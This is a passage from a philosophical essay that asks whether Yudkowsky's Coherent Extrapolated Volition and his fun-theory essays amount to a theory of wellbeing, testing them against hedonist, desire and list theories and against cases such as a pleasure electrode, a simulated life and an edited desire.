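The fourth change is that people "had grown up farther together". Railton's adviser is an improved version of one person, but Yudkowsky wants the machine to include the conversations and social pressures that make people nicer, rather than predict what each person would become if they made decisions alone. The machine may leave out influences that people would rather not have, such as the most appealing trash television. A recluse's volition would then depend partly on what other people would have said to him. This strengthens Rosati's objection, since an adviser shaped by decades of company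 the recluse never had may have little in common with him.

The rest of the definition covers how the machine should use the results. The machine should keep options open where predictions diverge, act where wishes agree, and follow people's wishes about which of their desires count and how the procedure itself should work. Most of this is unnecessary in an ideal-adviser theory, because each person has a separate adviser and nobody has to combine the advice.

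### Whether CEV is a theory of wellbeing

One reason to read CEV as a theory of wellbeing is that Yudkowsky keeps asking what would help Fred, and helping someone usually means making them better off. Arbital explicitly presents CEV as an answer to what it means to help someone. If a friend asks for orange juice without knowing it is poisoned, bringing it isn't helpful. Informed-desire theory would easily explain why helpers should follow informed wishes.

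LessWrong's entry on CEV also describes the aim as making an AI act in people's best interests. It adds that people often use the term for what an idealized version of one person would want, with no AI involved. In that sense, CEV is very close to informed-desire theory.

The whole procedure is much harder to read this way, partly because people's extrapolated wishes aren't confined to their own lives. According to Arbital, a few people who strongly oppose hurting animals could outweigh a majority who hardly care. The animals would benefit, and these few people would get what they want, but it isn't obvious that their own lives would go better. The case resembles Parfit's example of wishing for the stranger's recovery.

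The philosopher Jacob Barrett (2025) proposes a test that would exclude such wishes from wellbeing. On his view, something is good for me when I desire it for my own sake. The vegans want the animals protected for the animals' sake, so by this test the protection doesn't in itself benefit the vegans. CEV has no such test, and adding one would exclude the moral wishes that Yudkowsky wants the machine to take into account.

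His explanation of why wishes might agree even suggests that concern for others would have extra influence. He argues that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. By the same reasoning, a wish for everybody to flourish could have billions of supporters, while Fred's wish for a diamond may have only one.

CEV also produces a single output for all of humanity, whereas a theory of wellbeing evaluates each person's life, and how to weigh one person's good against another's is a separate ethical question. Under CEV, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. In Yudkowsky's most worrying example, which he calls a real possibility, 80% of people remain selfish after extrapolation and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. If the result of CEV defined what was good for each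 person, being disenfranchised would have to be good for the 20%, which is absurd.

Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the machine to satisfice, meaning to settle for something good enough rather than look for what is best. It would give civilization emergency first aid and leave people to decide their own future. He accepts that a solution acceptable to a wide range of extrapolated people may not be the best one for any of them. A theory of wellbeing, however, must be able to rank two lives even when both are good enough.

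CEV is an "initial dynamic", the first procedure that the machine runs. It can work out what procedure humanity would prefer and replace itself with that one, which might not extrapolate anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky starts with a collective procedure because a collective vote could replace it with an individual one for each person, whereas starting with individual procedures would leave no way to vote for a collective one. He doubts that any moral argument is so clear that every open-minded person would accept it, but if one were, the machine would adopt its conclusion in the next round. Even so, rival theorists of wellbeing could all support CEV, each expecting to win, although a vote can't make any of their theories true.

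In June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that the collective volition is the function that makes the decisions, including decisions about the AI's own code, rather than something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy. A machine designed to maximise wellbeing under a desire theory would measure how far the world matched people's desires and try to raise the total. The machine Yudkowsky describes is more like a delegate who acts as their constituents would have acted.

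In the paper, Yudkowsky also answers a reader who asked whether he was pursuing CEV because his moral philosophy was to want whatever everyone else wants. He says no. He values other people getting what they want "among many other values", and he would refuse to help with certain wants even if people held them coherently. He describes implementing CEV as his attempt "not to be a jerk".

CEV as a whole is therefore a policy for a powerful machine. The informed-desire theory is at most an assumption in the part that works out how to help a single person. Yudkowsky never states that assumption as a claim about wellbeing, so readers have to infer it from what he says about helping Fred.

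### Treasured things, emotions and infants

Yudkowsky also lists things he values, in terms that could pass for an objective list theory of wellbeing with happiness as one item. He writes that he values the "light in the heart of humanity", and names love, laughter, life, happiness, fun, fairness, compassion, self-reliance, naughtiness, serene wisdom, juvenile mischief and more. But some of what he values, such as fairness, may be valuable without benefiting the person who has it. Even as a list of what is good for people, it would answer only the enumerative question. Elsewhere in the paper, he presents the items on a similar list as things that the complexity of human minds leads people to care about.

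He also argues against programming a list into a machine. Suppose that what people care about in a possible future x is the sum of many separate drives:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only for illustration, and he notes that human psychology doesn't really run on such functions. Programmers who write down ten principles produce V₁ to V₁₀, at best rough copies of the first ten terms, and leave out the other 235. If liberty is the eleventh term, the machine may take away people's liberty to keep them safe.

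The argument is about what programmers know, and it leaves open whether a true and complete list exists. Arbital makes the same point about the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having for their own sake, which begins with life, consciousness and activity. According to the entry, the only way to get a complete list is to analyse human minds. Ruth and Omar could both accept this, so it doesn't settle the explanatory question.

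Yudkowsky also refuses to bias the procedure towards positive emotions, for example by extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He argues that the judgement that compassion is better itself comes from a human mind, and that the machine will already account for it as part of people's wish to be better.

This concerns which motives should shape the machine's decisions, not whether those decisions should make people happy, so it isn't a rejection of hedonism. He even uses happiness as a standard in one of his objections to starting with individual volitions, which is that doing so would lock people into a world that might not be the happiest one for them.

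Yudkowsky's discussion of infants is harder to reconcile with informed-desire theory. A six-month-old does not wish to become an adult human, a goal he attributes only to its genes and its parents. If a machine extrapolated the infant's mind in isolation, the result might be a vastly more capable infant that never grew into a human being. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise not wish for what others would call rescue. Yudkowsky writes that taking infants off their course towards humanness in the name of individual choice "seems like following philosophy off a cliff".

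A theorist who identifies the infant's good with its own extrapolated wishes would have to accept the super-infant as a success. A perfectionist can easily object that growing up completes the infant's nature, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim this. He mentions the bereft parents, and says that even if he disagreed with his present view he would fear making a mistake. He leaves the matter to the extrapolated majority, and allows that a later civilization might let the infants go their own way. The passage shows that he won't let an individual's extrapolated wishes settle how to treat that individual, but it doesn't commit him to an objective list of goods.

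Arbital later defended including very young children among the people whose wishes count. It argues that ignoring powerless people would be unfair, that the children will live in the future the machine creates, that leaving them out might offend their relatives, and that "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary, but none of these reasons is about what is good for a child.

### Personal CEV and the ideal adviser

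In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) examine the part of the procedure that deals with one person at a time, which they call personal CEV. They argue that working out a CEV for all of humanity might require at least part of it. Personal CEV resembles Railton's theory closely enough that the same objections might apply.

They see one important difference. An ideal-adviser theory tries to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so it needs a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a technique to help an AI find out what is good for a person, so it only needs to be accurate enough to be useful, as a thermometer can be even if it sometimes gives a wrong reading.

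Muehlhauser and Williamson then consider four objections from Sobel. The first is that a person has a different ideal self at each moment of life, and these selves may disagree. The second and third are that Sobel's amnesiac adviser may misjudge the remembered lives or go insane. The last is that an adviser used to near-perfection may think the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as people might view their own lives after a severe brain injury.

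Muehlhauser and Williamson respond by adapting Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of these versions vote and trade with one another. This lets the disagreeing selves reach a decision without giving any of them amnesia. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the last objection probably still applies, that no member would have the experience to compare their own life with all the others, and that members chosen at random might mostly be mad.

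The comparison with a measuring technique weakens the case for calling CEV a desire theory. If personal CEV detects what is good for someone, something other than its output must make those things good, and Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say what. A hedonist could use the same parliament if informed selves were good judges of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) had recommended theories of idealized preference as a promising approach to machine ethics for the practical reason that human values are complex and hard to specify.

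In a long comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a writer calling himself Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, stresses that a machine needs instructions it can compute. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless unless the program has a test for winning. CEV tries to supply something similar by accurately modeling how a person decides, then replacing the person's beliefs in the model with the AI's better ones. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it to be water, would then get water.

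He also suggests an answer to the objection about being better off dead. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, which makes their choices inconsistent. The extrapolation would have to remove that inconsistency anyway. The adviser would then stop seeing an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own, and could still predict how much the person would enjoy an improvement.

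Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes a stronger claim than Muehlhauser and Williamson do. According to the entry, people who ask what is right are really asking what they would conclude if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The entry compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. People can miscount the apples, and a pill that makes them see seven doesn't change how many there are. Similarly, a pill that made someone approve of murdering children wouldn't make it right.

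On this account, the right answer is by definition the one that extrapolation would reach. But the entry is about what is right and which outcomes people should want, which is a broader subject than a person's own good. Someone could accept the whole entry and still be a hedonist about wellbeing, if they thought that people's happiness was only one of the things worth wanting.

### Later versions and their critics

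Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 paper that it was already obsolete and that he might scrap CEV in 2005. He was referring to his mistake of confusing CEV as an initial dynamic with CEV as a pleasant world to live in, and including rules that belonged only to the second. He kept the central idea and returned to it more than once.

Arbital lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control. This version drops the earlier idea of growing up together and narrows becoming the people we wish we were to self-knowledge and self-control. For a single person, it is closer to Railton's adviser. The machine would still act only where extrapolated people agreed. For example, it would stop anyone from being turned into paperclips but wouldn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

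The entry's clearest test of pleasure against preference also uses pizza. A diner prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no topping is the favourite. According to the entry, one reasonable way to help is to measure which slice the diner would enjoy most. But giving vegetarians pepperoni would be less helpful, even if it would taste best to them. Enjoyment can therefore decide the choice when preferences don't, but it doesn't override a settled preference. This rules out a purely hedonist account of helping. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because the vegetarians may be refusing for the sake of the pigs.

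Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares described CEV again in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to ideal observer theories in ethics, which Muehlhauser and Williamson warn readers not to confuse with ideal adviser theories. Ideal observer theories explain moral judgements by the reactions of an idealized spectator, while ideal adviser theories concern one person's good. The comparison therefore fits CEV better as a proposal about what a machine should do than as a theory of wellbeing. Yudkowsky and Soares want the machine to solve enough problems to avoid a catastrophe, and they allow that CEV may be the wrong approach. They consider the subject a distraction as long as nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal.

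Some critics object to the idea of a single endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats CEV as the purest example of the belief that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover, and finds that belief unhelpful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing without assuming that it can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint, and expects many people and organisations to pursue different goals.

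The objection is a fair criticism of the more hopeful parts of the 2004 paper, but CEV doesn't require people to agree about everything. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky says the machine should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition and leave acceptable options open elsewhere. He also accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should fail safely. He and these critics disagree about how much agreement to expect.

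*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception, a machine following CEV would deceive people. The paper proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes couldn't override. It defends this standard on the grounds that it is useful for almost any goal, so the defense doesn't rely on a list of things that are good in themselves. Under this standard, a machine might have to be honest with someone even when deception would benefit them.

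### The four interventions under CEV

If extrapolated wishes are the only standard, an intervention counts as wireheading only if those wishes would reject it. CEV has no other basis for valuing pleasure from an electrode less than pleasure from a friend's company.

Fred might want the electrode after full reflection while humanity as a whole wanted to forbid it, perhaps because people thought it undignified or feared that society would suffer. Such a ban wouldn't show that the electrode was bad for Fred, because only his own informed wishes about how his life should go could show that.

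The 2004 paper gives no verdict on any of the four interventions, because its proposal is to have the machine find the answer. Yudkowsky warns against relying on present reactions. Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by some of the improvements made by 2000, and he is sure that something about a good future would horrify us too. But he writes that extrapolation draws on the part of a person that recoils from an outcome. Disgust at the electrode is therefore some evidence of what people would conclude, though they might lose that disgust if they knew more.

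Whether the machine would endorse the electrode depends largely on how it treats cravings that an adviser might acquire just by imagining the current. In the comments on personal CEV, Yudkowsky imagines a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks heroin is a wonderful idea. He doesn't want the machine to treat that enthusiasm as a reason to give him heroin, and wants his current values to judge the addict's experience. This removes one argument for the electrode, but a person whose current values already put pleasure first could still choose it. Arbital also mentions a civilization whose members "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their brains, and treats it as a reason not to defer to whatever people happen to think in a thousand years. The example shows why such an accident would be bad, but not what informed people would choose deliberately.

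Whether CEV would allow the simulated life depends on whether people would still want it if they knew that their friends were only parts of a program. Yudkowsky's guesses about a pleasant future include rules that people can understand and use to predict and control their world, which someone deceived about everything around them would find difficult. But he deliberately keeps these guesses out of the initial dynamic, so the machine doesn't have to follow them. *Position* is right that CEV has no separate protection against a deception that informed people would endorse.

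Few people would object to a raised mood baseline, but CEV wouldn't necessarily raise everyone's. In the 2004 paper, preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the machine should stop people destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill everyone's life with them. Yudkowsky later moved this rule out of the initial dynamic too. If people wanted the machine to satisfice, it might make a better mood available and let each person decide.

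Yudkowsky himself noticed a difficulty with the edited desire. He wants the machine to protect what people will predictably value, but the machine will be one of the main influences on what they come to value. If it edits the woman to love her house, the future self it consults will approve. He writes that he is still working out the order in which the machine should consider these things to avoid an infinite regress.

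His later remarks, including the heroin example and the pill that can't make murder right, support judging the edit by the informed values the woman had before it. But Arbital defines the standard separately for each person at each moment, so the problem with Railton's adviser returns if the machine extrapolates her wishes again after the edit. Extrapolating only once, before the machine has changed anyone, would avoid this, but it would also prevent the machine from learning from any later change in people's values, including the ordinary changes that come with growing up.

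## Fun theory: a list of goods that must also be enjoyed

CEV leaves a machine to work out what people want from the future, but in his blog essays Yudkowsky describes what he wants himself. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) opens by recalling a talk in which the futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

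Yudkowsky thereby grants that the pill would feel as good as a hedonist could want. One reader of the essay doubted that such a pill could work, because people would look for their accomplishment and find nothing there. If that reader is right, a hedonist would also refuse the pill, as a poor source of joy, but Yudkowsky refuses even a pill that works perfectly.

### The argument against reducing value to happiness

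Yudkowsky's target is the claim that all values come down to happiness, whether one's own or other people's. He accepts that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about something else, as legislators did when they outlawed oral sex. But this shows only that happiness should have settled that particular question. His argument can run as follows:

1. People tend to do things that make them happy.
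2. A result of an action need not be the reason for it, and one reason need not be the only reason.
3. So values reduce to happiness only if happiness is the sole thing that ever justifies a choice. It isn't enough for happiness to play a part in every choice, or even the largest part.
4. The pill supplies the joy of discovery without the discovery. If joy were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to prefer research to a more enjoyable pill.
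5. Yudkowsky does prefer research, and on reflection he sees nothing wrong with preferring it. His values therefore don't reduce to happiness.

He illustrates the second step with a headache. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he values the pain relief for its own sake, but he may have taken it mainly to keep writing.

Yudkowsky also argues that if happiness were the only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain how we care about other people except as sources of a warm glow. This is a good objection to the view that people act only for their own happiness, but not to a utilitarian who wants everyone to be happy, since he allows elsewhere in the essay that such a person can care about others. That leaves the pill as his only argument against the utilitarian.

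The pill doesn't refute hedonism about wellbeing either. The fifth step, like a refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine, shows what someone values, which may not be what benefits him.

### Full value and its two components

Yudkowsky then asks whether the things that make people happy would have any value without the happiness. He imagines a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures nobody will ever see, and decides that he wouldn't value it. He can't think of any lifeless object that he would value for its own sake. His moral intuition, he writes, "appears to require both the objective and subjective component to grant full value". For science to have full value on this view, someone has to make a real discovery and take joy in it.

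Applied to a person's life, this is a hybrid theory. The word "full" leaves room for partial value, and the headache suggests where some of it lies, since relief from pain is worth having even if nothing else comes of it. With G for worth and E for enjoyment, as before, the formula that fits best is

W = E + GE

On this reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view, enjoyment counts for something by itself, worthwhile things count for nothing unless someone enjoys them, and enjoying worthwhile things counts for much more than enjoyment alone. The evidence for the second claim is thin. The room in the screensaver example contains no people, so the example doesn't settle what Yudkowsky would think of Sarch's man, who achieves a great deal and feels neither pleasure nor pain.

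In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim. He imagines three powerful minds that each share almost all human values but lack one, and says that in each case the future "becomes null". A mind without boredom replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that cares about pleasant feelings, but not what they are about, feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that cares about everything except experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

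If losing one ingredient destroys all value, strict multiplication fits better than the formula above. But Yudkowsky is describing a whole future controlled by one such mind. Many people have never been bored by their work, or have taken comfort in a false belief, and nobody would conclude that their lives were worthless. His claim about futures can be true even if an individual life can lose one good and keep most of its value.

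The 2007 essay also covers much more than wellbeing. Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he values for themselves. He explains why he values freedom by discussing where to steer the future and how well humanity will have done with it. If an unseen puppet master arranged everyone's success, he would think less of humanity's performance. This judgement of the species doesn't imply that each person with a successful life was worse off.

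### Seven requirements

The later essays are better evidence about wellbeing, because they are about what a life would be like for the person living it. Some of the laws in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, are only about fiction. Most of the others require one or more of seven things.

| Requirement | Yudkowsky's advice | Would a convincing feeling be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Leave out activities that people think they should enjoy but don't, such as endless hymns | Yes |
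| Novelty | Give people new experiences, preferably ones that teach them something | No, they must really learn |
| Challenge | Clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges | No, they must be able to fail |
| Real consequences | Don't divide a life into episodes that have no effect on one another | No, one event must really affect the next |
| One's own strength | Let people do things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build | No |
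| Self-direction | Let people plan their own futures under stable rules that are the same for everyone | No |
| Ties to real people | Don't replace complicated partners with artificially perfect ones | No |

Hedonists can accept the first requirement as it stands. They can accept the other six only as ways to produce enjoyment, and Yudkowsky sometimes defends them that way, with claims about how satisfied people would be. In *Harmful Options* (2008), he argues that a diner who chooses from fourteen desserts has to pass up thirteen, and that losses affect people more than gains do. Similarly, a luxury car looks worse beside one rival that is faster and another that uses less fuel. *31 Laws of Fun* extends the point to challenges, which feel less real if people could skip them at any time, even to those who never do.

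*High Challenge* (2008) gives a different kind of reason. Yudkowsky takes to its conclusion the familiar prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games instead. Games can be difficult, so other programs will help people play them. It would be simpler to make the games easier from the start, and the easiest game is a screen that permanently displays "YOU WIN".

He concludes that a long life needs goals that are good to pursue as well as to reach. Some goals, such as curing cancer, are only good to reach. If an alien superintelligence offered a cure for thirty dollars, someone who had spent twenty years looking for one should buy it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of the search. Once people have cured cancer, the goal is finished, so it can't give meaning to the rest of a very long future.

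Yudkowsky expresses this by asking for values over "4D states", which include how things develop over time, rather than 3D states, which are arrangements of the world at one moment. A superintelligence could give someone who had stayed in bed the same memories as someone who had made a journey. The two would be in the same final state, but only one would have had what Yudkowsky calls "the true effort, the true victory, and the true experience". This answers a reader's objection that the final state already includes the journey because people's brains store their memories. In Yudkowsky's example of a race, the other runners must be real, no outside power may have chosen the winner, and each runner must depend on her own skill and willpower. She must also be conscious of the race, but he doesn't say she has to enjoy it.

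### How long novelty could last

Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Novelty* (2008) that a challenge can be real and still be pointless. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who is a human mind running on a computer. A program Peer uses to manage his own mind gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has already written over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand.

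Yudkowsky finds this passage "utterly horrifying". He complains that carving table legs is not a worthy use of a human-level intelligence, which is more a judgment than an explanation. His other complaint, which can be used as a test, is that Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he hadn't learned from earlier ones, and that a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time.

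The test is a problem for anyone who hopes to live for a very long time, because the more they learn, the less they have left to learn. People who solve their first Rubik's Cube discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest almost undisturbed. They learn less from a second cube, or a larger one. Cleverer people learn faster, so they might seem bound to run out of things to learn sooner.

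Yudkowsky replies that greater intelligence also brings new problems within reach. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but it will never understand the cube. The problems a mind enjoys are neither trivial nor impossible for it, and they change as the mind grows. The number of problems a mind can represent grows roughly as 2ᴺ with its size N. He suggests that even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as N², there would still be more than anyone could get through before outgrowing them. This is a conjecture, because he offers no way to measure how many enjoyable problems there are.

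Yudkowsky finds some support in the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find how many steps the longest-running machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops. For one to four states the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The answer for five states, 47,176,870, was a conjecture when he wrote, and mathematicians proved it in 2024. No single procedure can compute the whole series, so finding more of the answers may require new insights forever. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but inconclusive, and anticipates the reply that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger machines.

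*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) restricts the demand for novelty. Nobody should get bored with breathing or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it sees its own code and realises it has been doing the same thing over and over. People need novelty at the levels in between, in what they do and discover. He thinks this need evolved because it made our ancestors explore, and that people now want novelty for its own sake.

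### Altering the world before altering minds

A benefactor could also satisfy people by making them easier to satisfy. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that changing minds and emotions is far more fraught, ethically and technically, than changing bodies and surroundings. Yudkowsky advises looking for a solution in the environment first, and then preferring small changes to the mind over large ones.

He gives his reasons in *Changing Emotions* (2009). His main example is a man who wants to become a woman in brain as well as body, though some readers disputed his assumptions about how much the brains of the two sexes differ. A sudden change on that scale might replace the man with somebody else, and a gradual one would need a long series of working intermediate minds. Yudkowsky warns more generally, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." The man may have intended to change back, but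 Yudkowsky asks why that intention should bind the person he has become.

The edited person's contentment therefore can't show that the edit was good. Yudkowsky doesn't want to keep present emotions forever, and doubts that anyone will still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun goes cold. He infers that there must be criteria for telling good emotional changes from bad ones, and ends the essay by asking what they are.

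In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky considers the Culture, a civilization in Iain Banks's novels where vastly superior machines called Minds take over the role of main character. He asks whether readers wouldn't prefer the same quality of life without the Minds. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that people could either keep such powers well away from human affairs or change their own emotional makeup so that they "don't mind being unnecessary".

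If the second remedy works, being unnecessary is bad for people only because they mind it. But Peer doesn't mind carving table legs, and Yudkowsky thinks that makes Peer's situation worse. So some of the seven requirements seem to hold however people come to feel about them, while the wish to matter may be one that people could give up without loss.

Suppose a superintelligence could write a better history of the woman's town than she could, and do it in a second. Both of Yudkowsky's remedies would leave her wanting to write. The first would keep the superintelligence out of the archive so that her work still mattered. The second would let her keep writing but stop her from minding that nobody needed her book.

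### The four interventions

Of the four test cases, Yudkowsky is clearest about the electrode. He doesn't want to become "a pleasure center in a vat", which he thinks would waste humanity's potential, and in *High Challenge* he says he doesn't wish to be "a happy blob". The electrode provides enjoyment and none of the other six things, so it is wireheading. His objection about wasted potential concerns humanity, but the user's own life also lacks challenges and friends.

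He rejects the simulated life almost as firmly. He would be disturbed if people retreated into holodecks, the artificial environments of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with characters who had no minds, even if they never found out. He wouldn't enter a holodeck himself, even if he could take a pill to forget he was in one. The simulated life does preserve some of what he asks for, since its user can really learn things, and can really struggle if the program doesn't decide the results in advance. But she lacks real people, and her successes have no consequences outside the program. He would find it much harder to reject a simulation that she shared with other conscious people, since nothing in his example of the race requires a physical track.

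Peer's desire to make table legs is an edited desire, like the woman's. Her case is milder, because she keeps her friends and her job and doesn't spend her days repeating one task. But she loses a long project that would have taught her something and tested her abilities, and gains a wish that is already fulfilled. By the standards of *Complex Novelty*, the edit is wireheading, and her satisfaction with the house doesn't count in its favour.

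The raised mood baseline counts as a success under fun theory, though the method calls for some caution. Yudkowsky observes that an unskilled torturer can cause worse pain in thirty seconds than a highly skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. One remedy he describes is a world with more joy than sorrow, where people are stronger and less exhausted, and where mistakes still hurt but don't ruin lives. He would first try to achieve this by improving people's surroundings. He would also have to check that people still got bored enough to look for something better to do, because a mood that eliminated boredom would remove their reason to seek novelty.

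The reconstructed formula, W = E + GE, gives the same results. Applied to the invented worth and enjoyment scores from the earlier comparison of list and hybrid theories, it gives 20 for the ordinary life, 10 for the electrode, 16 for both the simulated life and the edited desire, and 35 for the raised baseline.

### What makes the listed things good

In fun theory, the answer to the enumerative question (which things are good for people) includes novelty, challenge and friendship. On one reading, the answer to the explanatory question (what makes them good) is that people would want them on reflection. Fun theory would then describe what people would want, and CEV would be a procedure for finding it out. The two projects would fit together, although fun theory looks like an objective list theory and CEV looks like a desire theory.

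Good evidence supports this reading. Yudkowsky rests the arguments of the whole series on asking readers whether this is what they would want, on reflection, for themselves and others. In *High Challenge*, he denies that "because it's human nature" can justify anything. He instead justifies rejecting passive bliss on the grounds that he, as a human being, doesn't wish to become passive. He calls what we wish we were our "humane nature", which is very close to the CEV paper's phrase about the people we wished we were.

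Other passages that seem to support the reading are less decisive. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky writes that any criterion for improving on human morals would exist physically in human brains and nowhere else, and that valuable things appear only because someone who values them creates them. Both claims are about how valuable things come to exist, and they leave open what makes those things good.

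Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics from earlier in 2008 complicate the matter further. In one of them he imagines creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps, and who approve of a heap when the number of pebbles in it is prime. He thinks these creatures are pursuing what is prime, not disagreeing with us about what is right. In his view, "right" refers to a fixed standard, the one that humans happen to care about, and changing human brains would not change it. He relies on this in *Changing Emotions* when he warns that people who replaced their emotions at random would end up doing "what is prime, instead of what's right".

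Yudkowsky therefore disagrees with both Ruth and Omar. Suppose an accident gave everyone on Earth a reflective, well-informed passion for table legs. Ruth would have to conclude that carving them had become good for people. Yudkowsky would deny it, and Omar could agree with him. But Omar also thinks informed people want good things because those things are good for them, whereas Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty because they happened to evolve that way, and he expects most possible minds to do without it. In his view, human wishes determine which standard people use when they call a life good, but that standard refers to learning, effort and love, and it stays the same if the wishes change.

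Fun theory and CEV are still compatible on this account. A machine that extrapolated people as they are now would apply the same standard Yudkowsky applies when he asks what he would want on reflection, and it could correct him. He doesn't claim completeness in *31 Laws of Fun*, where he notes that he didn't happen to write about humour, and he tells authors that they are doing well if their ideals change as they write. If the machine reported that humanity would choose bliss, he could conclude that he had guessed wrongly, or that the machine had changed people in the wrong way while extrapolating them.

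Neither conclusion settles what is good for one unusual person. In Yudkowsky's telling, Peer modified himself to love table legs. Under the rule that worked best for desire theories, an edit is acceptable if the person's original, informed self would have welcomed it, and Peer's original self apparently did. Yudkowsky condemns the result anyway. He might say that Peer didn't foresee what he would lose. If Peer did foresee it, Yudkowsky is judging him by what humans in general would want rather than by what Peer wants. For Peer, that would be a list theory, even if the list were based on what humans want.

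### Tastes, edited boredom and replies from hedonists

The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, asked in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom* whether the essay described the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they get money, status and sex. They may want a new car every year, but for status rather than to learn anything from it. Another reader added that some people play the same short racing game thousands of times, or go bowling, and that a friendly AI would waste resources by giving them something more complicated.

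Someone defending Yudkowsky replied that these lives vary more than they seem to from outside, and that people would find real repetition unbearable. Both sides offered only anecdotes. Surveys about experience machines don't help, because they test attitudes to reality, not novelty. A list theorist could insist that the bowlers are missing something regardless of what they would want. Yudkowsky can't dismiss them so easily if his list depends on human wishes, because the wishes of contented bowlers are part of the evidence. In his instructions for fiction, he makes a similar demand of people who may only want to relax. He also wrote that he could see himself carving one table leg if he could learn something from it, and a reader asked whether he wouldn't carve four so that he could have a table.

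Boredom could also be edited out of people. Yudkowsky allows them to exempt breathing, and even their knowledge of how their own minds work, from boredom. A hedonist may ask why the exemptions should stop there, since someone who never tired of her favourite afternoon could enjoy it for ever. Yudkowsky can't reply that she would be irrational, because he warns against supposing that every rational agent must get bored, and expects that a paperclip-making machine would use the best method it had found again and again. His answer has to be that people now want novelty for its own sake, and that they would lose it even if the edit stopped them from wanting it.

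This answer depends on his conjecture about the supply of novelty. If there is always more to discover, keeping the ability to be bored does people little harm and leads them to new things. If the discoveries ran out after ten thousand years, people who could still be bored would be frustrated forever, and removing their boredom would look more like mercy than wireheading.

Several hedonists replied to Yudkowsky. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* complained that he kept mentioning "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel nothing but pleasure, as if it were supposed to be horrifying. The commenter was more horrified by the idea of proving theorems for ever, like Sisyphus, without making life any easier. But an eternity of joyless theorem-proving would also fail Yudkowsky's test, because he requires enjoyment as well as achievement. The example therefore doesn't help decide between his view and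 hedonism.

A reader of the 2007 essay argued that happiness must be the final reason for every action. On this view, if Yudkowsky values discovery and someone else doesn't, valuing it must make Yudkowsky happy. But the reader also described this use of "happiness" as a convention, like writing QED at the end of a proof. If "happiness" means whatever people ultimately aim at, then a scientist who refuses the pill and is miserable doing research is still pursuing happiness, and the word no longer refers to a feeling that a pill could supply.

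In a more difficult exchange under *High Challenge*, one reader pointed out that anyone who became orgasmium, even briefly, would never want it to stop. Another, Emile, answered that people whose brains had been replaced with jelly wouldn't complain either, and that a wireheaded brain is one that no longer works. The first reader asked what it no longer works for. It still produces experience, and a separate program could watch for danger and keep it alive. It may have stopped serving evolution's purposes, but people have no duty to serve those. Emile's comparison does show that a lack of complaints proves nothing, since jelly that feels nothing and a brain that feels wonderful would both fail to object. But to call the blissful brain broken, Emile needs an account of what a brain is for besides feeling good, and a hedonist about wellbeing doesn't accept that it has to be for anything else.

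## Deep Utopia: several values and no stated theory

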